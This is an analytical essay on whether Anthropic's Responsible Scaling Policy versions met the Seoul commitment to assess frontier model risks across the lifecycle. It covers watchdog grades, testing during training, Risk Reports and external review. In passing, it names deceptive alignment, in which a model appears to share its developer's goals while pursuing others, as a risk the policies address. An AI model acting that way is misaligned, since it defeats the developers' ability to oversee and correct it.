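# Did Anthropic meet Seoul commitment I on lifecycle risk assessment?

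## What commitment I asks of Anthropic

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, gave Anthropic a B- overall on its Seoul Tracker, which grades AI companies on the safety promises they made in Seoul in 2024. No company scored higher. The announcement of the grades doesn't include a separate grade for commitment I, the promise to assess a model's risks across its lifecycle. The B- mostly reflects Anthropic's written policy in February 2025, so it is weak evidence of whether the company carried out the assessments or did them well.

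### The Seoul summit and its promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later, and the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records their addition on 7 February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the total as 20.

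The document groups eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes". Commitments I to V fall under the first outcome, managing risk. Companies promise to assess the risks of their models (I), set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). Commitment VI covers accountability inside the company, meaning who is responsible and what resources they have. Commitments VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. All eight apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

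The only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it handles severe risks, before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic had already published such a policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The duty to assess risks has no end date and covers each frontier model that a signatory builds.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, and the signatories named no body to decide whether a company had kept them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the government's press release but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". When reporters asked the responsible British ministry about mandatory rules, it said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul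 Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Paris summit could have held companies to account, but France rebranded it as an "AI Action Summit" and focused it on investment and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says companies presented their safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. Nonprofits, academics and people posting on forums were therefore left to judge the companies by their own criteria, which is why a small watchdog's report card came to matter.

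### The wording of commitment I

Commitment I is three sentences long. The quotations here come from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy of the government document in an online archive of AI policy.

Commitment I says without qualification that companies "will" assess the risks of a frontier model "before deploying that model or system". The word "that" suggests they should assess the version they release. In December 2024 OpenAI released a model called o1 with a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project and posts on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, drew attention to a later addition to that card. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find out what harm it can do) and its own dangerous-capability tests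 had used a near-final version of o1. OpenAI said the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions, so the earlier results still applied. That may well be right, but it is a judgement call, and a company could use the same argument to avoid retesting after much larger changes.

The signatories also left "deploying" undefined. Most readers will take it to mean public release, but a developer's staff may use a model for some time before that. Johnston notes that Anthropic's policy counts internal use as deployment. If so, the assessment has to come before employees start using the model.

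The promise to assess risks before and during training is weaker, because the companies agreed to do so only "as appropriate". They did not say when it is appropriate or who decides. Before training there is no model to test, so a company has to forecast the risks from how much computing power it plans to use and what its previous model could do. During training it can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

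They promised assessment "across the AI lifecycle, including" the stages just described. They did not name the period after release, but "including" suggests that the list is not complete. South Korea's minister of science, Lee Jong Ho, described the lifecycle as "design, development, deployment and use" when he welcomed the commitments. Many companies seem to have understood it similarly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

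Under the second sentence, an assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Scores on dangerous-capability tests therefore aren't enough. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen poses much less risk if its filters hold up under attack than if an unskilled user can get past them in a few hours. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, which tools it can operate, and how hard it would be to steal. The sentence uses "should" rather than "will", so it reads more as guidance than as a promise. It would be odd to give the difference much weight, though, because measuring what a model can do without checking its safeguards doesn't amount to assessing the risk.

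Under the last part of commitment I, assessments should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with external evaluators including independent organizations and the company's home government. This is the weakest part of the commitment because companies promised to consider results but not to obtain them. A company that gave no outsider access to its model could say it had no external results to consider. Commitment VIII has a similar gap, since companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in risk assessment. The preamble is firmer because the signatories affirm "internal and external red-teaming" as a current best practice that they will implement, without the qualifier "as appropriate".

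Even red-teaming by outsiders may not count as evaluation. An early forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, argued that it doesn't, because a proper evaluation means giving the model to people skilled at drawing out its full abilities. By that standard, according to the post, no company in May 2024 was adequately sharing its models before deployment.

Put as questions to Anthropic, the wording yields five tests:

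1. Before deployment: does it assess every frontier model before release, without exception?
2. Before and during training: does it assess the model at these stages too, or have a good reason not to?
3. After release: does it go on assessing a model that people are already using?
4. Content: do the assessments weigh capabilities, context and the strength of the safeguards?
5. Evaluations: do they draw on tests by outsiders as well as its own?

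Only the before-deployment test rests on explicit, unqualified wording. The test for the period after release is inferred from the word "lifecycle", so a company that failed it could fairly argue that it had never promised to meet it.

### Two readings of "as appropriate"

Most disagreement over commitment I is likely to come from the training clause. Suppose a hypothetical company trains a new model for four months without testing it, then spends six weeks on the finished model. Its staff and two outside groups check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They find some worrying abilities, so the company adds safeguards and everyone tests again before the model goes on sale.

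On a lenient reading, this company has kept commitment I in full. It thoroughly assessed the model before deployment, which is the part it promised without conditions. Thephrase "as appropriate" left assessment before and during training to its discretion. The company could also defend skipping tests during training. A half-trained model often performs worse than the finished one, so a reassuring result at month two is weak evidence that the finished model is safe, and the time might be better spent testing the version people will use.

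On a strict reading, the company has failed. Suppose the model could already give serious help with a weapon three months into training. For the rest of training, it sat on servers whose security the company had chosen for a weaker model, and nobody knew. Someone could have stolen it, and employees might have been using it as well. Testing just before release does nothing about dangers that arise earlier. The strict reader will say that testing during training is nearly always appropriate for frontier models, because nobody can be sure what the next one will do.

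The rest of the document favours the strict reading. In commitment IV the companies promise, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can hardly keep a promise not to develop a model if it first assesses the risks after development is over. Commitment II includes monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, which is also hard to do with a single assessment at the end. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an earlier UK government guide for developers, makes much the same point. It observes that new capabilities and risks can appear during development, and treats evaluation as informing decisions about training and security as well as release.

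The qualifier still matters, because the governments and companies chose to include it for training and not for deployment. It presumably covers cases such as a minor update to a model that the company has already tested at length. But even a lenient judge can expect a company that skips tests during training to explain why, because Commitment VII asks for public transparency about how companies carry out the other commitments.

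### Promise, practice and quality

People can judge Anthropic against commitment I by asking any of three easily confused questions: does its policy promise the risk assessments, does the company carry them out, and are they good enough to catch a real danger?

Under the Seoul document, companies are to "demonstrate how they have achieved" the commitments by publishing a safety framework. This is confusing because a framework mostly states what a company intends to do, and it can't demonstrate that the company has done it.

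Reviewers often assess only what companies promise, since anyone can read a policy. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to assess what the frameworks commit each company to do. A company could score highly in such a study and still ignore its own policy. Checking whether it follows the policy requires other evidence, such as system cards, test dates and accounts from outside testers. The quality of the risk assessments is the hardest to judge from outside, because readers of a system card see only the results the developer chose to publish and may know little about how hard its testers tried.

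The answers can differ for the same company. The forum post from May 2024, written "off the top of my head", said that OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to regular risk assessment, while Google only "aims" to do it. Yet it credited both Google and Anthropic with good assessments of dangerous capabilities, and said OpenAI was probably doing them too but hadn't published the details. On this account, Google was behind OpenAI in what it had promised but ahead in what it visibly did. Johnston describes his tracker as "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there is evidence, on their implementation, so the Midas Project's grades mainly assess what companies promised.

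### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's promise is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, a voluntary policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as the first such policy from any company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, sums up the September 2023 original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. That commitment covers training as well as deployment, so Anthropic had bound itself in a way that fits the strict reading of commitment I before commitment I existed. The policy has worked largely through capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place. A model crosses one threshold, in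 the text reproduced as AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The company has rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The company now also has a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a page on its website, says that the RSP remains the company's own view of best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires. The Midas Project's grade of February 2025 applies to the much earlier version of October 2024.

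## How the Seoul Tracker graded Anthropic, and why

The Midas Project appears to have judged that Anthropic kept its Seoul commitments, but gave it only a B-. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that mirrors the tracker's marks, lists Anthropic's overall result as "Fulfilled". The tracker's own entry on Anthropic was not available, so this section does not include the mark for commitment I, the passages behind it or the reasons for it. The closest thing to a published reason is a general complaint that the companies' risk thresholds were vague and incomplete.

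### Who gave the grades, and how

Johnston announced the tracker on LessWrong on 10 February 2025, the day the companies' safety frameworks were due. The Midas Project issued a press release nine days later. For each company, the tracker marks each of five components as fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled and gives an overall letter grade. The press release doesn't explain how the five verdicts determine the grade.

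The grades come from the Midas Project, a small advocacy group founded in early 2024 that relies mostly on unpaid volunteers for its campaigns. When it finds that a company has gone back on a policy, it publicly presses for a correction and tries to mobilise employees and customers, so it has some reason to grade harshly. It has no obvious financial reason to favour one company over another, since it says it takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors or from their leaders.

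Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He asked for feedback and said he would update the tracker as companies changed their policies. He hoped the report card would show outsiders that some voluntary frameworks deserve more trust than others. Letter grades are good enough for that purpose, but they are a poor guide to whether one company kept one clause, because a single letter covers everything the Midas Project looked at.

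### Whether the five components are commitments I to V

The Midas Project's home page mentions "five key components" without naming them. They are probably commitments I to V, which the Seoul document groups under managing risk, but nothing confirms this. The press release describes the Seoul promise as one to adopt "red line" risk evaluation policies, which roughly matches those five commitments. However, it also faults companies that failed to "publicly fulfill" every component, and public disclosure falls under commitments VII and VIII. Johnston could instead have drawn up five headings of his own that cut across the eight commitments.

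If the match holds, Anthropic's mark on commitment I was almost certainly "fulfilled". According to the Midas Project, ten of the sixteen companies failed to fulfil at least one of the five components, so six fulfilled them all. Anthropic had the highest grade and an overall result of "Fulfilled", so it must have been one of the six. It therefore passed on commitment I, if that was one of the components. These results don't show why it passed. Johnston may have relied on the policy's rules for testing before deployment, the tests Anthropic had already published, or both.

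The match would also mean that the tracker left out commitments VI to VIII, including the one on how outsiders take part in assessing risk. Under commitment I, companies are only asked to consider external results, so a company could have earned full marks on the tracker while giving outside testers very little access.

### Anthropic and the other fifteen

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the fullest count of the results. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This agrees with the press release, which combines the last two groups as the ten that failed. The press release also lists six F grades, which probably went to the six companies that fell short, although neither document confirms this.

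Coming first was not much of an achievement, because some of the competition was weak. The press release names Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten companies. Brittney Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the Midas Project's newsletter, that by the deadline xAI had only a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. No company received an A, so the Midas Project evidently didn't grade on a curve.

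Johnston had expected better safety frameworks from the companies. Many people supported the frameworks because they hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would try to outdo each other on safety to attract staff and win public trust. Others saw them as a way for companies to try out different practices, so that governments could later write the best ones into law. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

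Johnston's comments on two rivals from the same period suggest what he was looking for. Meta had promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", which he took to mean that Meta would implement them if it suited Meta. Google had written that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether a policy with such a condition could fulfil a commitment, or whether it was more like the safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance without binding itself to them. He didn't object to statements of intention, but he wanted companies to label them as such. He seems to have thought that Anthropic had done this and the other two hadn't.

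### Fulfilled, but only a B-

The simplest explanation of Anthropic's result is that it did well on compliance and less well on quality. A company can easily do this because companies commit under the Seoul text to assess their models' risks, but the text sets no standard for how thorough the assessments must be. Johnston also treated these as separate matters when he wrote that both the "compliance and quality" of the policies were worse than he had hoped.

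The Midas Project publicly reported one quality problem, finding the thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive" across all the companies. In practice, bad thresholds greatly weaken a risk assessment, so this complaint is relevant to commitment I. On a narrow view it concerns only commitment II, which covers setting thresholds.

The first issue is vagueness. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly" help an amateur make a biological weapon. In the company's trial, amateurs using the model get 40 percent of the steps right, while those using only a search engine get 25 percent. The policy doesn't define "significantly," so the company has to decide whether the difference counts after it has seen the result, when it has a finished product and customers waiting. The assessment may have been careful, but it didn't settle whether the model needs stronger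 safeguards.

A company can follow its policy fully and still miss a danger if the policy's thresholds are incomplete. For example, if the policy has no threshold for large-scale political manipulation, nobody at the company is obliged to test for it.

The Midas Project did credit many companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with specifically addressing risks that safety experts had warned about. These included the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. This matters for commitment I because a company is more likely to test for a danger that its policy names.

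All of this is too general to explain Anthropic's grade. The complaint about thresholds applied to every company, so it can help explain why none got an A, but not why Anthropic scored higher than, say, OpenAI. The press release also doesn't identify a threshold in Anthropic's policy that was too vague, or a risk that the policy left out.

### A grade for an old policy

The Midas Project does not appear to have regraded Anthropic since February 2025, although Johnston planned to keep the tracker current. The group's home page still introduces the tracker with the words "The deadline has now arrived", even though it also lists later work such as The OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI. Gallagher's article criticises Anthropic's latest policy at some length and refers readers to Watchtower, the group's newer dashboard of changes to company policies and violations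 of them, but gives no new letter grade.

The tracker's B- applies to the policy that Anthropic adopted on 15 October 2024, which was in force when the tracker appeared. Anthropic replaced that version on 31 March 2025, seven weeks after Johnston announced the grades. It revised the policy again on 14 May 2025 and has made larger changes since.

Johnston continued to comment on the policy in forum posts from around May 2025, where he looked at how Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for AI research and development, meaning a model's ability to do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. As far as he could tell, the company had split the October 2024 threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. He found the new scheme confusing and said he was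 reading it as an outsider.

Johnston's main objection was that the thresholds were too high. The October 2024 policy had included an earlier "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. He wished Anthropic had put the lower threshold there, and thought models had just about reached that level. He wanted the company to practise carrying out its policy before it was "suddenly hit with an endless supply of fully automated remote workers". This is a good argument, and it applies to risk assessment as much as to safeguards. A company whose first difficult judgement is about a very capable model will probably make mistakes, and it would be better to make them on a weaker one.

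Johnston also noticed a gap at the lower threshold. Anthropic would have to produce an affirmative safety case about misalignment, an argument backed by evidence that the model won't cause harm by pursuing aims of its own. But if he had understood the policy correctly, Anthropic's existing safeguards against misuse would be enough, and he thought misuse might be the greater worry at that point. He did see some logic in the change, guessing that Anthropic had moved the October research threshold up to the next level because a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons looked close, while the automated researcher looked further off.

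### The pressure on Anthropic's testers

Gallagher's article contains a more serious worry about risk assessment, from Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. In 2026, he explained why the company had dropped its binding commitments in version 3.0. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

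Anthropic's old policy was strict because so much depended on the test results. That also gave the company a strong reason to want particular results, and its own staff ran and interpreted the tests. Vague thresholds make this worse, because the incentive has the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He may well be right, but he is describing his own company, and Gallagher points out that no outside body checks whether a developer has followed its framework.

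The tracker could hardly have caught this. A reviewer reading the October 2024 policy would have seen firm consequences for crossing a threshold and reasonably counted them in its favour. Gallagher still calls the policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. She criticises version 3.0 for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet the required safeguards. That promise belongs mainly under commitment IV, not commitment I.

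Gallagher doesn't accuse Anthropic of releasing a model without assessing it. Her complaint about Google comes much closer to that. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and Gallagher concluded that users had probably been working with an unannounced new model. If so, Google had pointed to an assessment of the wrong model, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to assess the one being deployed.

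Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the Midas Project's grade. The closest it came was its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings" over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

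## What Anthropic's policy promises at each stage of a model's life

Under the policy in force when the Seoul Tracker appeared, Anthropic had to assess its strongest models before releasing them and arguably had to test them during training too. The current policy has no rule about testing during training, but it requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, which the earlier policy didn't.

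### The October 2024 rules

Under version 2.0, Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that underwent a comprehensive assessment. If it is, Anthropic must carry out a new comprehensive assessment. If not, "no further testing is necessary".

A model qualifies as notably more capable if its effective compute has risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and the software around the model have accumulated. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic estimates it from performance, so the rise is fourfold if the new model does as well on tasks such as coding and science as the old one would have done with four times the training computation. Anthropic counts the other improvements in calendar time because it has no good way to measure them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the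 employee in charge of the policy, can also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to do four things:

1. Map the likeliest and most damaging ways the model could cause harm, and argue that it hasn't missed a major one.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skills.
3. Try hard to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.
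4. Forecast informally how much scores will rise before the next round.

The testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" finish within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable.

The policy puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. For example, if a model answers laboratory questions as well as an expert, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice make a pathogen, Anthropic can't show that the model is safely below the threshold for biological weapons. It must then treat the model as having crossed that threshold, apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3, and check that the model doesn't need even stricter ones. This partly answers the complaint about vague thresholds because, under the policy, an unclear result leads to stricter safeguards by default.

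### Release, internal use and afterwards

The October 2024 policy does well on assessment before deployment. Anthropic may deploy a model only if the model is far enough below the thresholds or has the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic has to assess the model to know which applies. A minor upgrade gets only the preliminary check, which seems reasonable if the earlier assessment still applies.

The clearest shortfall in the text that the Midas Project graded concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic had no threshold for them and kept them on a list of capabilities to investigate, promising "either pre- or post-deployment testing". The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to sell a model that was good at finding new software flaws before testing it for that ability. Commitment I has no exception for dangers that a company is still studying.

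Internal use is harder to judge. The policy's deployment safeguards protect against misuse by employees as well as customers, so on a strict reading, staff could not use a new model until Anthropic had assessed it. But Anthropic set no explicit deadline tied to the start of internal use. The month Anthropic allowed for testing starts when the model becomes notably more capable, and employees might already be using the model by then.

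After release, Anthropic continues the preliminary checks on existing models "as needed", and six months of improvements can trigger a new comprehensive assessment. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic must also monitor how well they work and approve them again at least once a year, which goes beyond what commitment I clearly requires.

The policy also meets the commitment's requirements on content and outside evidence. Anthropic must test ASL-3 safeguards against realistic attackers and take account of external evaluations "when available". Like the Seoul text, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to obtain any external evaluations.

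### The stricter rule of 2023

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was more explicit about training. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". It also promised to forecast, before each training run, what the model would be able to do and how likely it was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts were for executives and the board and weren't binding, but there is little else to assess before a model exists. In the 2024 version, forecasting became part of the comprehensive assessment, so Anthropic no longer had to make a separate forecast before each training run.

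The 2023 tests also had a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design them to give a warning when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. With tests at every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly avoided a warning would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test. Training could therefore continue during testing.

A partly trained model may do badly on tests even though it has much of the underlying ability, because it hasn't been through all its fine-tuning. Anthropic knew this, and its answer in 2023 was to fine-tune the checkpoint before testing it.

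In 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and replaced the three-month interval with the six-month one. It said frequent deadlines had pushed its teams to prioritize the number of evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible and justify testing less often and more carefully, but they don't explain why Anthropic left out the words about testing mid-training.

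### A run that reaches 20 times the last model

Suppose Anthropic finishes testing one model on the day it begins training the next. The new run lasts five months and adds effective compute at a steady rate, ending at 20 times the tested model's level. Anthropic then fine-tunes the new model for two months and releases it at the end of month seven.

The 2023 rule requires tests at 4 and 16 times the old level. The next test would come at 64 times that level, which this run never reaches. The three-month rule adds tests at months three and six, if the other tests don't restart the three-month count.

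The 2024 rule is less clear, because what it requires depends on whether a checkpoint counts as a "model". If it does, Anthropic must do a comprehensive assessment at 4 times the old level and another at 16 times. If only the finished model counts, one assessment before release is enough.

| End of month | Effective compute against the last tested model | 2023 rule | 2024 rule, if checkpoints count | 2024 rule, if only the finished model counts |
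|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | Test | Comprehensive assessment | None |
| 3 | 12 times | Test | None | None |
| 4 | 16 times | Test | Comprehensive assessment | None |
| 5 | 20 times, training ends | None | None | Comprehensive assessment before release |
| 6 | 20 times, fine-tuning | Test | None | None |

Counting checkpoints is probably the better reading, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the main phase of training, and a footnote treats a fourfold increase as the default amount of further training between assessments. But the policy no longer mentions testing mid-training, so Anthropic could defend the reading that excludes them.

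The choice matters if the model becomes dangerous during training, say at 18 times the old level, halfway through month five. Under the 2023 rule, a well-designed test would give a warning from 3 times the old level, so Anthropic would see the warning at the 4-times test and pause. If checkpoints count under the 2024 rule, the assessment at 16 times happens just before the model becomes dangerous, and the forecast should show the danger coming. If only the finished model counts, Anthropic learns of the danger after training has ended.

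Counting checkpoints also leaves a gap, because the finished model is only 1.25 times beyond the checkpoint assessed at month four and so needs no further comprehensive assessment before release. Anthropic would have tested thoroughly during training but not tested the version it sells, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

The 2024 policy explicitly requires measurement during training only if a model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic can't provide. Anthropic must then monitor any new model in training and pause if it becomes as capable as the first. For ordinary runs, the 2023 policy clearly required testing during training, but the 2024 policy only arguably does. The 2024 policy still meets the commitment if "as appropriate" is read leniently. On a strict reading, the 2023 policy meets it, and the 2024 policy does so only if checkpoints count as testing during training.

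### Small changes in 2025

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without changing what triggers an assessment. In version 2.1, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. This slightly strengthened the duty to assess because it gave Anthropic more to test for.

The same revision removed a 2023 promise to define the tests for the next safety level before first training a model at the current one. In its place, Anthropic promised only to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that thresholds don't fall naturally into neat levels. That may be true, but a company is better prepared to assess a model if it has written the tests before training it.

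Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. This weakened the safeguard requirement but did not change the duty to assess risk.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these rules with version 3.0, which dropped the preliminary check, the fourfold trigger and the comprehensive assessment. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it had released to the public. The reports also had to cover models used only inside the company if they posed significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this included any internal model doing large-scale research without human direction.

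A Risk Report must bring together the ways a model could cause harm, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, and the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic must then state the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is very close to the assessment described in commitment I, and it is a real improvement on a policy built mainly around whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also strengthens assessment after release, because Anthropic must keep reassessing models that people are already using.

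The reports don't follow the release schedule, so Anthropic added a rule for new models. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had to publish an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it had already analysed publicly. The policy doesn't explicitly say that Anthropic must assess a model before releasing it, but it comes close by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments". The duty to assess models before deployment remains, but the policy states it less firmly than it did in 2024.

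Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so employees could use a model for some time before any published analysis was due. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company's practice may go further than its policy.

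The July version also covers fewer risks from internal models than the February one. The risk of chemical or biological weapons alone no longer brings an internal model into scope. The model must pose a danger of pursuing harmful aims of its own or automating research. Reports can also now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic argued would make thorough reports easier to produce. The narrower scope modestly weakens the policy, and the delay seems minor.

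Neither version has a rule for testing a model during training. In the example above, Anthropic could complete the run without a test and still comply with the policy. Anthropic might well test anyway, and it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating risks. But someone who reads "as appropriate" strictly would expect the policy to require such tests or explain their absence, and it does neither. The rewrite is clearly weaker on this part of commitment I than the policy it replaced.

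### When outsiders must review the reports

Anthropic said in 2026 that it would work towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by independent experts, which goes beyond commitment I. The reviewers would need to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They would see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Anthropic's policy makes a review compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outside researchers couldn't properly judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. By July, the policy defined that threshold as the point where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or where AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

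Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9x. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 81x. Anthropic also specified that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

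In February, Anthropic said that its models didn't yet require external review, although it was running pilots. Version 3.2, in April, improved the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of Anthropic's management and helps choose its board, request an external review and approve the reviewers.

### Assessing without promising to pause

The most controversial change in version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's duty to pause in response to its risk assessments. Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they all have strong safeguards of their own. The change doesn't directly reduce Anthropic's duty to assess risks.

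Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought some future safeguards would be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

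Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

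This is a good argument against relying on a simple pass or fail, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, because the old policy already treated a model as dangerous if its risk was uncertain. Anthropic's real objection was to following that rule at higher levels if its competitors didn't.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause in any case. A footnote in the 2024 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the coverage of internal models, which they said no other frontier company provided in a structured way.

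Williams and Freund worried about trust, because many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. They also worried that other companies might now weaken their own promises without adding comparable reports. They pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

Without an automatic pause, Anthropic's testers have less reason to play down a worrying result, as Karnofsky argued, so their reports will probably be more candid. But the company can also more easily ignore a finding that doesn't require it to act, so the reports are probably less likely to change what it does.

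Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The announcement concerned release, while the old promise also covered training.

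### Anthropic's own case that it meets the Seoul commitments

Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that the document "also helps satisfy" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It kept that sentence through both revisions in 2025 and dropped it in version 3.0. Anthropic now makes the connection on its web page about voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026.

There, Anthropic describes assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle" and names the Seoul commitments among those it is addressing. It lists regular evaluations "at defined intervals", thorough testing before release, and outside evaluations by METR and by British and American government bodies. The list covers most of commitment I, but it begins with "we may employ", so it is closer to a description of methods than a promise to use them all. It also doesn't specifically mention testing during training. The "defined intervals"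 fit the old policy better than the new one, which sets intervals for publishing reports, not for running tests.

The page also links the Seoul commitments to the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's separate document for legal compliance. That framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic left out of the thresholds in version 3.0. Anthropic can therefore reasonably point to the framework if someone complains that the thresholds omit those risks.

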